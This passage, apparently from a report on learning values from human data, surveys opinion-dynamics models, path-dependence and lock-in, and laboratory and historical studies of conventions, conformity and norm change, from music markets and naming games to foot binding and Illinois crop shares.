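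If the siblings are still averaging, they will soon agree on 2/3, so a learner that acts on today's disagreement will be out of date. A second poll would reveal this, but it would not distinguish siblings who have kept half of their first opinions from siblings who ignore one another, since neither group is still moving. To tell them apart, someone would have to change who hears whom. If Ann left the discussion, Ben and Cara would drift back to 0 in the family that kept half of its first opinions, but stay at 1/4 in the family whose members ignore one another.

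Even watching one person respond to one message may not show which rule they follow. Starnini and colleagues distinguish assimilation, in which people move towards the view they hear, from distancing, in which they move away from it. They also describe directional updating, in which any argument against a proposal makes people more opposed to it, whatever they thought before. Suppose someone mildly opposed to a new tax becomes more opposed after talking to a friend. If the friend was more strongly opposed, this could be assimilation or directional updating. If the friend was also opposed, but less strongly, it could be distancing or directional updating.

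Averaging, with or without bounded confidence, never moves anyone outside the range of initial opinions, but distancing and directional updating can. If a population's most extreme views arose through either of these processes, nobody held them before people started talking, and a learner that treated them as deep convictions would be mistaking the effects of discussion for values people already held.

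### How well researchers know which rule applies

Flache and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the field had many theoretical models but few empirical tests. Researchers could explain almost any pattern of opinion in several ways, but could not reliably predict how opinions would change in a particular place. A model that fitted one setting might fail in another. For example, people influence each other more strongly face to face than through a computer.

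The basic models have changed little since then. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a broad overview, still has separate sections on the voter, DeGroot, Friedkin–Johnsen and bounded-confidence models. In the May 2026 version of their review, Starnini and colleagues still describe data as sparse compared with the number of models. Researchers disagree about whether seeing opposing political views on social media makes people more polarised or less.

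Researchers can now use a record of people's interactions to estimate how close two opinions must be for one person to influence another. They find the threshold, ε, that makes the record most probable. This estimate assumes that bounded confidence is the right kind of model. Repeated opinion surveys and laboratory experiments on averaging offer more direct tests of the rules by which people change their opinions.

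Some researchers now replace the rules with language models that play the people in a simulation. Starnini and colleagues report that these simulated people often respond as humans do in experiments, but that the effects tend to be too large and members of the same group can be too alike. Learning values from human data requires estimating how much people within a group differ and how strongly they affect one another, so such simulations cannot yet make up for the missing data.

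## Path dependence: the urn model and experiments that run history more than once

In several of the models so far, a population could have ended up somewhere else if early chance events had been different. The mathematician George Pólya helped introduce the simplest model of this kind in 1923. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats the process.

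A birdwatching forum could grow in the same way. Its two founders disagree about whether luring birds with recorded song is acceptable. Each newcomer adopts the view of a random member and never changes it. If the first newcomer accepts the practice, two of the three members do, so the second newcomer will accept it with probability 2/3.

The share of members who accept recordings jumps around at first and then settles. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the main theorem, which is that the share always converges, but if the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Early newcomers largely determine it. If eight of the first ten accept recordings, there is a 97 per cent chance that a majority will accept them in the long run. By the time 750 of 1,000 members accept them, the final share will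 probably be within three percentage points of 75 per cent.

A pollster who surveyed the forum at 1,000 members and again at 100,000 would therefore get nearly the same result. The share is stable only because the forum has grown too large for newcomers to change it much, so its stability doesn't show that it reflects something lasting about birdwatchers. A second forum with identical founders and newcomers might have settled on 20 per cent.

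A learner with data from only one forum cannot tell copying from taste, even with a complete record of the newcomers' views in order. Pemantle shows that the probability of a sequence of draws depends only on how many balls of each colour it contains. So in a forum that settles on 75 per cent, the newcomers' views look exactly like those of people who each independently accept recordings with probability 75 per cent. Data from several similar forums could separate the two explanations, because independent newcomers with the same tastes would produce similar shares in all of them.

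The outcome is different if some newcomers decide for themselves. Pemantle describes a variant by Bernard Friedman in which each draw adds balls of both colours. Even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, the share of red balls approaches half in every run. In the forum, suppose one newcomer in ten decides independently, and 70 per cent of these independent newcomers accept recordings. The forum's share then approaches 70 per cent whatever the founders thought, but the forum has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the remaining gap. If only one newcomer in a hundred decides independently, it has to grow by a factor of about 10^30.

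### Increasing returns and the keyboard

The forum's newcomers copy at random, but people often have a reason to join the larger group. For example, *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, points out that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more connecting lines use it.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose that 45 per cent of birdwatchers prefer app A for recording sightings and 55 per cent prefer app B. They arrive in random order and choose once. Each values their favourite's advantage as much as ten extra users, so they pick it unless the other app leads by more than ten. Once one app leads by eleven, everyone picks it, and its lead can only grow. This happens after about 90 choices on average, and about one time in ten the winner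 is A, the app that most people like less.

The result is lock-in, in which one option stays dominant and becomes very hard to dislodge. Arthur concludes that the winner need not be the most efficient technology, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not dislodge it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, describes the process as non-ergodic, meaning that small events do not always average out. In Young's models of norms, small events eventually do average out because people, unlike the app users, keep reconsidering and sometimes deviate.

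The best-known alleged case is the QWERTY keyboard. Arthur and another economist, Paul David, presented it as a poor design that survived because of its early lead. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis examined typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboard designs. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its rival, the Dvorak keyboard, and judged it about as good as any alternative. Ergonomic studies have put Dvorak's advantage in typing speed at only 2 to 6 per cent. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, also call the idea that QWERTY is inefficient a misconception.

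This is a good objection to the claim that typists are stuck with a bad keyboard, but a weaker one to path dependence. If several designs were about equally good, quality cannot explain why QWERTY beat the others. A learner could reasonably infer from QWERTY's popularity that it is a decent layout, but not that people would prefer it to one they had never tried. No one can rerun the nineteenth century to see how often QWERTY would win.

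### Eight music charts from one list of songs

Researchers can rerun history on a small scale. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Its 14,341 visitors, most of them from a site for teenagers, could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors to their own "world" had downloaded each song. There were eight worlds, all starting with zero downloads, and the researchers assigned people to them at random.

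The researchers measured a song's quality by its downloads among visitors who chose alone. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among those visitors. The same song's success also varied widely from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The team ran the experiment twice, first with the songs arranged at random and then with them in a single list, the most downloaded at the top. Success was more unequal and harder to predict in the second version. Salganik and colleagues point out that people in a world with strong influence seem to agree more about music, so success looks predictable in retrospect. A learner with data from one world would see that agreement but not the charts from the other seven worlds.

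### A head start on real websites

Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues tested in 2014 whether arbitrary early success also matters outside an artificial market. They ran field experiments on Kickstarter, Epinions, Wikipedia and Change.org (Healy 2014, *Success breeds success up to a point*). On Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects, they picked projects with no donations and randomly gave each one zero, one or four.

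*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) reports that projects that received four donations went on to attract about eight times as many further donations as those that received none. But they attracted only about twice as many as projects that received one, a difference that could be due to chance, and they were no more likely to reach their funding goal. On Epinions, a product review site, four positive ratings led to only 19 per cent more later ratings than none. A University College London press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), likewise reports that doubling the help did not double the success.

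The Change.org experiment with 200 petitions found no significant effect. A replication with 400 petitions, *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* (2016), found that people were more likely to sign petitions that already had more signatures, though the effect was small. In Pólya's urn, by contrast, a colour that starts with four balls to the other's one receives, on average, 80 per cent of the balls added later.

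### Does quality catch up?

Van de Rijt also went back to the music data and found that the worlds had been moving towards agreement. He compared each world's ranking with the ranking among people who chose alone. In the first version of the experiment, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69 for the first half of the downloads and between 0.73 and 0.81 for the second half. If people had ignored one another, the second-half correlation would have been about 0.79.

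He suggests that 48 songs were too many for anyone to try, so early visitors missed some of the best ones and later visitors used the download counts to find them. On this account, copying helped the better songs succeed. In the second version the correlation rose in seven of the eight worlds. In the eighth, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that topped all the other charts.

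Van de Rijt then ran a larger test. About 3,500 people answered seven questions, such as which of two works of art they preferred, and saw how many earlier participants had chosen each answer. He rigged the starting counts so that an answer that only 31 to 41 per cent chose on their own appeared to have about 93 per cent support. The first hundred participants chose it about half the time, which reduced its lead, and later participants chose it less often. All seven questions ended with a majority for the answer that people preferred when choosing alone. Across all participants, the rigged answer's share of real choices was within five percentage points of its share among people who saw no counts.

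These results are encouraging for a learner because they suggest that visible popularity often distorts choices only temporarily. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues also conclude from an experiment that social influence need not make success unpredictable (*Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*).

The correction depends on people being able to see the alternative. In another version of van de Rijt's test, participants could choose only between the answers of two randomly selected predecessors, so they had no choice if both had picked the same one. Under this rule, the less appealing answer kept its majority on two of the seven questions. Van de Rijt thinks that lock-in outside the laboratory usually has causes of this kind, such as media coverage, limited shelf space or punishment, and that an urge to follow the crowd is rarely enough to cause it.

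### When the parties swap sides

Political opinions seem to be more vulnerable. In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) asked equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans about 20 unfamiliar issues, including robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They randomly assigned participants to ten worlds. Participants in eight of the worlds could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, while those in the other two could not.

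The gap between the parties was more than twice as large in the worlds with this information. But for 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more supportive in some worlds and Republicans in others. Between any two of the eight worlds, the party more likely to agree with a statement differed 49 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. A system that learned Democrats' views in one world could predict the next Democrat's views there quite well but be useless in another world.

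The first ten people to answer had a large effect. The gap between the parties among those ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. The gap in the worlds without influence predicted it less well, with a correlation that the paper gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

Unrelated opinions also clustered together, as in Axelrod's model of villages. In two of the worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think that life would be better in 100 years, but in another they were more likely to. On average, the correlations between opinions in one world explained only 3 per cent of the variation in those correlations in another.

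A second experiment reduced the influence of early answers. Participants first had to explain why a party might hold a view and predict which party would be more likely to agree, with a chance to win $100. Many predicted the opposite of what earlier answers suggested. The correlation was 0.69 with opinions in the worlds without influence, but fell to 0.42 with the first ten answers. Macy and colleagues conclude that outcomes become unpredictable when social influence outweighs a position's own appeal.

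### Why some leads last

Neither experiment showed any sign of the parties drifting back towards the positions they took without influence. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, offer an explanation for the difference from van de Rijt's results. They look at how much more often people choose an option when it moves from just behind its rival to just ahead, and call this jump M. They compare it with d, the gap between the two options' chances when they are equally popular. Just after the less appealing option takes the lead, its chance of being chosen is

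1/2 + (M − d)/2

This is above one half whenever M is larger than d, so the lead can last. Suppose people choose option A 45 per cent of the time when the two are tied, which makes d 10 percentage points. If M is 20 points and the size of a lead makes no difference, people choose A 55 per cent of the time when it is ahead and 35 per cent when it is behind. In the long run, A's share will be either 55 or 35 per cent. A learner who took either figure as a measure of private taste would be wrong by ten points, and one who took the 55 per cent figure would also name the wrong favourite.

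Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on 57 questions from three experiments, including those of Macy and van de Rijt. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world for 27 of the 28 questions where M was larger than d, and for 5 of the 29 where it was not. Some of these leads might have disappeared in longer experiments.

Macy's participants knew which party was ahead but not by how much, so a tiny lead had the same effect as a large one. Macy and colleagues chose this design because it stops a lead from shrinking as dissenters accumulate. They also think it is realistic, since people usually know which party supports a policy better than they know how many of its voters do. That seems plausible for party politics, but less so for websites that display exact counts.

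### Who holds a view, and whether anyone does

All these experiments concern opinions that people could form or change with little consequence. Visitors to the music site took part only once, and nobody had to live with a choice for years or raise children by it. Macy and colleagues selected issues on which people had few settled opinions, and they accept that religious and cultural commitments shape views on matters such as reproductive rights. Their results are good evidence that early chance events can decide who takes which side of a new controversy, but very weak evidence that people could have come to approve of murder, for example. To study values that formed over centuries, researchers have to rely on history, which happened only once in each place.

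Even the participants who chose alone came to the music site with tastes from the culture they grew up in, and participants in every world drew on that same culture. When van de Rijt's participants corrected a rigged count, they returned to the preferences they had brought with them. The experiment could not test whether a different cultural history would have produced different preferences.

Every world in Macy's experiment also had the same 20 statements, because the researchers wrote them. Suppose that 60 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans accept a statement in one world, and the figures swap in another. With equal numbers in each party, half the population accepts it in both worlds. A learner estimating what Democrats think would get opposite answers from the two worlds, but one estimating what the whole population thinks would get the same answer, so whether the data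 are contingent can depend on what the learner is estimating.

Pólya's urn cannot represent people thinking of new views, because no new colours ever enter it. One variant starts with a single white ball. Anyone who draws it puts it back and adds a ball of a colour that has never been in the urn. Anyone who draws a ball of another colour puts it back and adds one of the same colour, as before. A million draws produce about 14 colours on average, five of them in the first hundred. If each colour is a moral view that somebody happened to think of, two societies could end up with different lists of views, as well as different shares of people holding them.

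Developers can stop raters from influencing one another by hiding their answers from each other, as the researchers did for the people who chose alone. If Macy's team had done this, it would have got much the same answers from every world. But hiding answers would not produce any votes for a view that none of the raters had come across.

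## Laboratory experiments on conventions, copying and averaging

The music and party experiments showed where groups can end up when people see one another's choices. Other experiments test the steps the models assume, such as how a group settles on a convention, when it abandons one, and how people copy or average what they observe. In many of these experiments, researchers pay people for particular choices, so they know what each person has reason to want and can compare it with what a learner would infer from the person's behaviour.

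### Agreeing on a name

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, asked people to name a face in a photograph. In each round, participants played online in pairs and had 20 seconds to type a name. Both earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they did not. Each then saw what the other had typed. The face stayed the same, but partners changed, and nobody knew how many people were playing.

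In the mixed groups, anyone could meet anyone. In the rings, players met only the two nearest people on either side, and in the random networks each player had four contacts. Everyone in the mixed groups of 24 was using the same name by round 22, while in the rings and random networks several names remained in local use until the game ended. The most popular name had an average share of 30 per cent in the rings, 33 per cent in the random networks and 96 per cent in the mixed groups, one of which had 96 people.

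These results support Young's account of how conventions arise, in which people respond to a sample of what others did, without a leader or a view of the whole population. The payments favoured no particular name, and players who could type any name suggested more names than there were people in the group. Yet after round 22, choices in a mixed group were unanimous. A learner that observed only those later rounds might infer a strong shared taste, when players kept to the name only because using another one alone would have cost them 75 cents a round.

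Local links slowed agreement here, although they sped up change in Ellison's model. Centola and Baronchelli point out that such models usually have two options with different payoffs, whereas their players could invent any number of equally good names. The rings might also have reached agreement with more time. In simulations, the time a ring takes to agree grows with the square of its size, so a ring of 48 players takes four times as long as a ring of 24. The real games lasted only 25 to 30 rounds on average.

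A convention may not survive a change of partners. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, adapted a colour-matching game devised for baboons. Pairs of people settled on an arbitrary ranking of the colours, which determined what they chose whenever two colours appeared together. When experienced players then got a new partner, the new pairs formed a convention faster, but not the one the experienced player had used before. However, a newcomer makes up half of a pair, and so has much more influence than someone who joins a large society.

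### Dividing a sum

Unlike a shared name, many norms determine how much each person gets. Gallo (2020), in *Communication Networks in Markets*, tested how a population arrives at such a norm. Six buyers repeatedly bargained with a computer-run seller over 17 units. In each deal, the buyer and the seller each demanded a share. Both got what they demanded if the total was 17 or less, and nothing otherwise. Before making a demand, buyers saw a sample of the seller's recent demands from the other buyers they were linked to.

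Young reports that 11 of 13 groups reached a norm, meaning that at least five of the six buyers demanded the same amount for four rounds in a row. The buyers' share under these norms ranged from 9 to 14 units, or 53 to 82 per cent.

Some of this variation came from the links. When every buyer had four contacts, average demands were about 10 per cent higher than when five of the six had only one. Young's theory predicts this, because buyers who see only two past deals may lower their expectations after a couple of high demands, while those who see eight need more evidence. But 10 per cent of a typical demand is about one unit, and the norms differed by up to five units, so chance early deals probably mattered too.

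The buyers differed in what they had seen the seller do, but a learner might infer from their demands that some groups consider a much smaller share fair than other groups do. It is less clear that demands would differ this much between groups if the sellers were also people, because Gallo's seller was a program that adapted to past demands and could not resent a bad deal.

### Overturning a convention

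Young's model also predicts that a convention will hold until enough people deviate from it and then give way quickly. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* by having 194 people play the naming game in ten groups of 20 to 30. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers added people who used the same alternative name in every round, whatever anyone else did.

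In five groups, these committed people made up less than 25 per cent of the group, and at the end an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name. In the other five they made up 25 to 31 per cent, and most of the other players adopted the new name every time. In one case, a single extra committed person made the difference between failure and success.

It may seem odd that a quarter is enough, since players do best by using the name that most of their partners use. The explanation is that players see only a sample. Suppose that each remembers the last 12 partners, which is close to what Centola and colleagues inferred from their participants' choices. Let c be the share of committed people, x the share of everyone who uses the new name, and q(x) the chance that most of 12 random partners used it, counting half the chance of a tie. In a large group, x settles where

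x = c + (1 − c)q(x)

If c is 21 per cent, x settles at about 23 per cent, because few players happen to meet a majority of committed people. As c rises, more players switch by chance, and each switch makes others more likely. Once c passes about 24 per cent, the equation no longer has a low solution, and nearly everyone changes to the new name.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25 per cent is not a universal figure. In their model the tipping point is lower if people have shorter memories, and slightly higher if they are biased towards the established convention. Earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent, and *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) argues that much smaller groups may be enough. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* describes an experiment in which 148 people in 20 small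 groups chose between two options. Besides responding to how common each option was, people tended to stick with their own previous choice and to join whichever option was gaining ground.

Polls taken before and after the change would show nearly everyone abandoning one name for another, though the players still wanted only to match their partner. A poll taken just below the tipping point would also give little warning of the change. Centola and colleagues note that governments and other organisations can place committed people in online communities, and cite research on commenters whom the Chinese government rewards for steering discussions. A system that learned from such a community could pick up a convention that most members adopted only to get along with people paid to promote it.

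### Stuck with a norm that nobody prefers

In the naming game, the old and new names are equally good. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied norms that become bad for everyone. They recruited 1,020 students and divided them into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, students met a random member of their group and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Then the researchers switched people's payments, one person at a time, until everyone earned more from green. All the students knew this was happening.

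A student who chose a different colour from the partner paid a penalty, which was larger if more of the group was choosing the other colour. The first people to try green therefore paid the most. If b is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty, the tipping point is

0.5 − 0.5b/p

Once more than this share of people choose green, others benefit from switching even if they think their own choice will not influence anyone. The table shows how many groups switched under each of nine conditions.

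| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| News of preferences in other groups | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest to switch | 43% | 3 of 6 |
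| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

Somebody has to go first for a group to reach the tipping point. In Andreoni and colleagues' model, people go first if they expect this to speed up the change by enough rounds to make up for the penalties. They need more than six rounds in the baseline groups, but only one and a half in the groups with a larger gain from green. Based on the researchers' estimate of how much influence students thought they had, about one in a hundred would go first in the baseline groups and more than half in the groups with the larger gain. The model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions.

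Students who set the penalty themselves kept it too high and raised it over time. Andreoni and colleagues think the students wanted to avoid the losses from a disorderly change. They also found that people were especially likely to raise the penalty after paying a large one. This is a small example of how punishment can sustain a norm that leaves its enforcers worse off.

A learner trained on the last few rounds in the baseline groups would have inferred that students preferred blue, even though every one of them earned more from green. In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler draw a similar lesson for policy, that it is hard to know at any given time whether a norm reflects people's attitudes. Learning from the students who tried green early would not have solved the problem either, because they were more tolerant of risk and liked conforming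 less than the others, and so were not representative.

The learner would have got the right answer from the poll. But the poll also changed what it measured, because students who learned how many others preferred green could expect them to switch. A developer who asks people about an unpopular norm and publishes the results may help to end the norm.

### Enforcing a norm without believing in it

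*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) found that people sometimes criticise others for breaking a norm they don't support themselves. A learner can therefore be wrong to infer sincere support from such criticism, even though it seems like better evidence than compliance, which may only be an attempt to avoid trouble.

In one experiment, 52 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. The first two came from the same bottle, and the third contained added vinegar. Before rating the wines, the students saw the ratings of four other tasters, who praised the first wine and rated the second below the one with vinegar. A fifth taster then gave the two identical wines the same rating. A computer simulated all five tasters, but the students believed they were real.

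Of the 51 students in the final data, 27 rated the second wine below the first. Everyone then graded the other tasters' abilities. The students who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter above the majority when the grades were private, but below the majority when they were public.

A second experiment with 76 students used a deliberately nonsensical academic parody, presented as the work of an invented Harvard professor. On a scale where A counts as 4 and D as 1, students gave it an average of 1.6 in private and 2.7 after seeing others praise it. In public, those who praised it gave the dissenter lower grades than they gave the majority, but in private they gave both about equal grades.

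Willer and colleagues conclude that people criticise dissenters to show that their own conformity is sincere. In a third experiment, people did judge someone who had criticised a dissenter to be more sincere. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, reply that audiences are often alert to this motive and suspect the critic of hiding something.

One weakness of the wine experiment is that some of the 27 students who rated the second wine below the first may just have thought they tasted a difference, since eleven others rated it higher. That would not explain why their grades for the dissenter depended on who could see the grades. In a pilot with 18 students, the simulated tasters preferred the vinegary wine to the plain one, and the students did not go along with them. False enforcement may therefore need either some doubt about the right answer or much stronger pressure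 than strangers in a laboratory can exert.

These experiments support models in which people misstate their preferences to win approval, and show that the misstatements can also pressure others to conform. Public criticism, which may be insincere for this reason, is common in the text language models learn from. Private ratings, such as those developers collect from people working alone, avoid part of this problem, as long as the raters don't think the developers will judge them by their answers.

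### How strongly people copy majorities

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after several of his collaborators had given the same wrong answer. By Willer and colleagues' account, participants agreed with the wrong answer 32 per cent of the time. In *Conformists and Mavericks*, Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007) explain that this result, which psychologists often cite as proof of conformity, is not evidence for the kind of majority copying found in models of cultural transmission. For a majority to grow through copying, people must adopt the common option at a rate higher than its current share. In Asch's largest groups, 15 of 16 people gave the wrong answer, so participants would have had to agree with it more than 94 per cent of the time. They agreed far less often, but they could also see the right answer for themselves, so the experiment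 cannot separate the majority's influence from the influence of what they saw.

Efferson and colleagues therefore designed a task in which some people could learn only from what others did. Seventy students in Zurich chose repeatedly between red and blue. One colour gave 38 points on average and the other 30, but the amounts varied so much that one try of the better colour yielded more than one try of the other only about two times in three. Some students saw what they earned, while the rest saw only how many of the first group had chosen each colour.

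Among the students who saw only others' choices, some copied the majority disproportionately, as the models assume, and earned much more as a result. Others, whom Efferson and colleagues call mavericks, ignored how many people had chosen each colour. Copying the majority was profitable because the students who saw their own earnings leaned towards the better colour. Had they leaned towards the worse one, copying the majority would have lowered earnings. Nobody could see who was earning most, so the experiment does not test whether people copy the successful.

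Mavericks, who ignore everyone else, can stop a population from becoming uniform. If they make up 40 per cent of the population and split evenly between two options, the more popular option cannot exceed 80 per cent, even if everyone else chooses it.

*The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission* (Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich, 2016) reviews other experiments of this kind. In 2012, Morgan and colleagues tested nine predictions about when people copy, and the results supported all nine. Two of these were that people copy more when they lack confidence and when finding out alone is costly. But every experiment also found large, unexplained differences between people.

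Muthukrishna and colleagues showed participants between two and six lines for three seconds. Participants picked the one they thought was longest, saw what the others in their group had picked, and chose again. Of the 101 participants, 27 failed attention checks, which left 74. People copied more, and followed majorities more disproportionately, when there were more options and when more money was at stake. If that holds outside the laboratory, experiments with only two options have underestimated how much people conform.

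People copied majorities less strongly when the computer replaced some of the information about others' choices with random answers. This went against the models, which implied that people should then put more weight on large majorities, since these are less likely to arise by chance.

People with higher IQ scores copied less overall. But majority copying was strongest among those with the highest and lowest scores, which may mean that the highest scorers copied the majority only when it was useful. The researchers detected no effect of personality, social status or cultural background, though 74 people is a small sample for detecting one.

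Disproportionate copying of the majority may be rarer outside the laboratory. In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity*, Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) invited visitors to a zoo exhibit to write or draw their answers to questions on cards, and varied how many of the cards already on display had writing on them. The display influenced visitors roughly in proportion to the share of cards with writing, which is closer to random copying than to majority copying.

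A system that learns values from human data therefore cannot assume that people follow a single copying rule. How far a majority reflects private judgment depends on how many options people had, how much they stood to gain, and how many of them tended not to follow the majority.

### Chains of learners

Griffiths and Kalish's theory of repeated learning predicts that information passed along a chain of people will come to reflect what they find easy to believe. In 2007, Griffiths, Kalish and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this with pairs of quantities shown as lengths on a screen. The first person in each chain studied examples of how one length depended on the other, then predicted the second length from the first. The next person learned from those predictions, and so on for nine people.

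Some chains began with a rising line, others with a falling line, a curve or random points. Nearly all ended with a rising line, which people seem to expect before they see any evidence. The ninth person's answers mostly reflected human expectations and contained very little information about the original examples.

This result supports the theory, although the influence of the starting point should fade more slowly for values, because a child sees far more evidence of values than these participants saw of the lines. The experiment also doesn't show which moral views, if any, people find as natural as a rising line.

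### Averaging other people's estimates

Models of opinion dynamics usually assume that people average what they hear, as in DeGroot's model. A fully rational person would instead use Bayes' rule and consider that several friends may be repeating a single piece of evidence. Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri tested which description fits better, with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 university students in Mexico. Each participant got a private clue about which of two possibilities was true. They then guessed repeatedly, seeing their network neighbours' latest guesses each time.

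Chandrasekhar and colleagues estimated that 10 per cent of the villagers and 50 per cent of the students reasoned as Bayesians. The rest behaved as in a version of DeGroot's model where people follow the majority of recent guesses.

The difference matters most in close-knit groups. Suppose three friends all know one another, and each also knows one outsider. If the friends all start with the wrong guess and the outsiders are right, each friend hears two wrong answers and one right one. Someone who follows the majority will never change their guess, however many people outside the group know the answer. A Bayesian would eventually realise that the friends were only repeating one another's guesses. A learner that treated the three friends' answers as independent evidence would make the same mistake as the friends.

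Researchers disagree about whether social influence makes a whole crowd less accurate. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate each of several facts about Switzerland, such as crime figures, five times. Students who saw others' estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. A learner that treated their agreement and confidence as signs of reliability would have been misled.

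In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported a more encouraging result from 1,360 people in online groups of 40. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average estimate moved towards the truth. When one person was linked to everyone else, the average moved towards that person's estimate, which improved accuracy only if that estimate pulled the average towards the truth. This is roughly what we would expect from Golub and Jackson's work on influence.

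The average can improve because people who are nearly right tend to revise their estimates less. Suppose a house is worth £300,000, and two people value it at £300,000 and £200,000. If the first moves a tenth of the way towards their average and the second moves halfway, their estimates become £295,000 and £225,000, and the average rises from £250,000 to £260,000. Opinions moved closer together in both experiments, but the results differed on whether the average improved. Becker's much larger sample was better able to detect a modest gain.

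The improvement depends on accurate people being more stubborn. That is plausible for house prices, since someone who knows the market has reason to be confident. In moral disputes, people can be stubborn because they have thought hard or because they refuse to listen, and averaging gives both more influence.

### From names and estimates to values

Fewer experiments have moral content. One of the closest is *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (Szekely, Lipari and colleagues, 2021), which followed people for 30 days as they decided how much to contribute to a group that might otherwise suffer a loss. Stronger norms of cooperation developed when the risk of loss was high, and those norms were harder to change once the risk had changed. So the norms responded to people's circumstances, as anyone learning values from them would hope, but they also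 tended to persist after the circumstances changed.

Contributing to a group is still very different from holding views about religion, punishment or the treatment of animals. Most participants in the other experiments named faces, compared lines or picked colours, and had little to lose. In Andreoni's experiment, for example, sessions lasted less than 75 minutes and students earned about $36 on average. Outside the laboratory, someone who defies a norm may lose a job or a family. Stronger penalties would make tipping rarer and false enforcement more tempting, so on those points the experiments may understate how badly behaviour can mislead a learner.

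*Evolution of language*, a study of naming on eBay, warns that it is hard to generalise from small laboratory studies of conventions, partly because real networks have different sizes and structures. Groups of up to 96 people have settled on a shared name in the naming game, but the communities whose text trains language models have millions of members.

The researchers also chose the payoffs, so Andreoni and colleagues knew that students who chose blue were better off with green. This makes their experiment a clean test of whether behaviour reveals private preferences. But they changed those preferences by paying for a different colour. Outside the laboratory, people acquire preferences from parents, friends and habit, and even 30 days is too short for anyone to grow up with a norm and come to value it for its own sake.

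## Field and historical evidence on whether norms persist or adapt

Historical records and field surveys can track norms over generations, which laboratory experiments cannot. They show how long norms last, how suddenly they end and whether they change when people's circumstances do. But nobody assigned people to these norms at random, so causes are harder to establish.

### How foot binding ended

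Foot binding in China appears to have begun under the Song dynasty (960–1279), among concubines at the imperial court. By the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) it was common in all but the lower classes, who needed women to work. Families bent a young girl's toes back towards the heel and kept her feet in tight bandages for five to ten years. Her feet ended up three to four inches long, and she could not walk far or do most manual work.

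Young follows Gerry Mackie, who argued in 1996 that foot binding lasted because boys' families wanted brides with bound feet, so girls' families dared not stop. Repeated official bans failed. Reformers then organised "natural foot societies", whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet.

The promise about sons made it practical for families to keep the promise about daughters. Suppose 100 families join in a district of 10,000 families, and each has a son and a daughter. They are only 1 per cent of the district, far below any plausible tipping point, but their daughters can marry one another's sons. As with the hunters around the lake, a small cluster can change first if its members deal mainly with one another.

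Foot-binding had almost disappeared within a generation. That fits the view that most parents had wanted good marriages for their daughters more than bound feet. If so, a learner could not have discovered this from their behaviour a century earlier. But the reformers also campaigned on the harm to women's health, mobility and employment, so some parents probably changed their minds about the practice itself, though we can't tell how many from the speed of the change.

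Other norms adapt without disappearing. Duelling became deadlier as rapiers replaced broadswords and pistols replaced rapiers. The English and Americans kept their pistols, but the French later went back to rapiers, with rules that limited serious injury, so duellists could still defend their honour with less danger.

### Crop shares in Illinois

Many Illinois landowners rent out their farms for a share of the harvest. Young and Mary Burke studied a 1995 survey of several thousand farms and found that more than 98 per cent of these contracts gave the tenant a half, three fifths or two thirds. Half was customary in the north of the state, and the two larger shares in the south.

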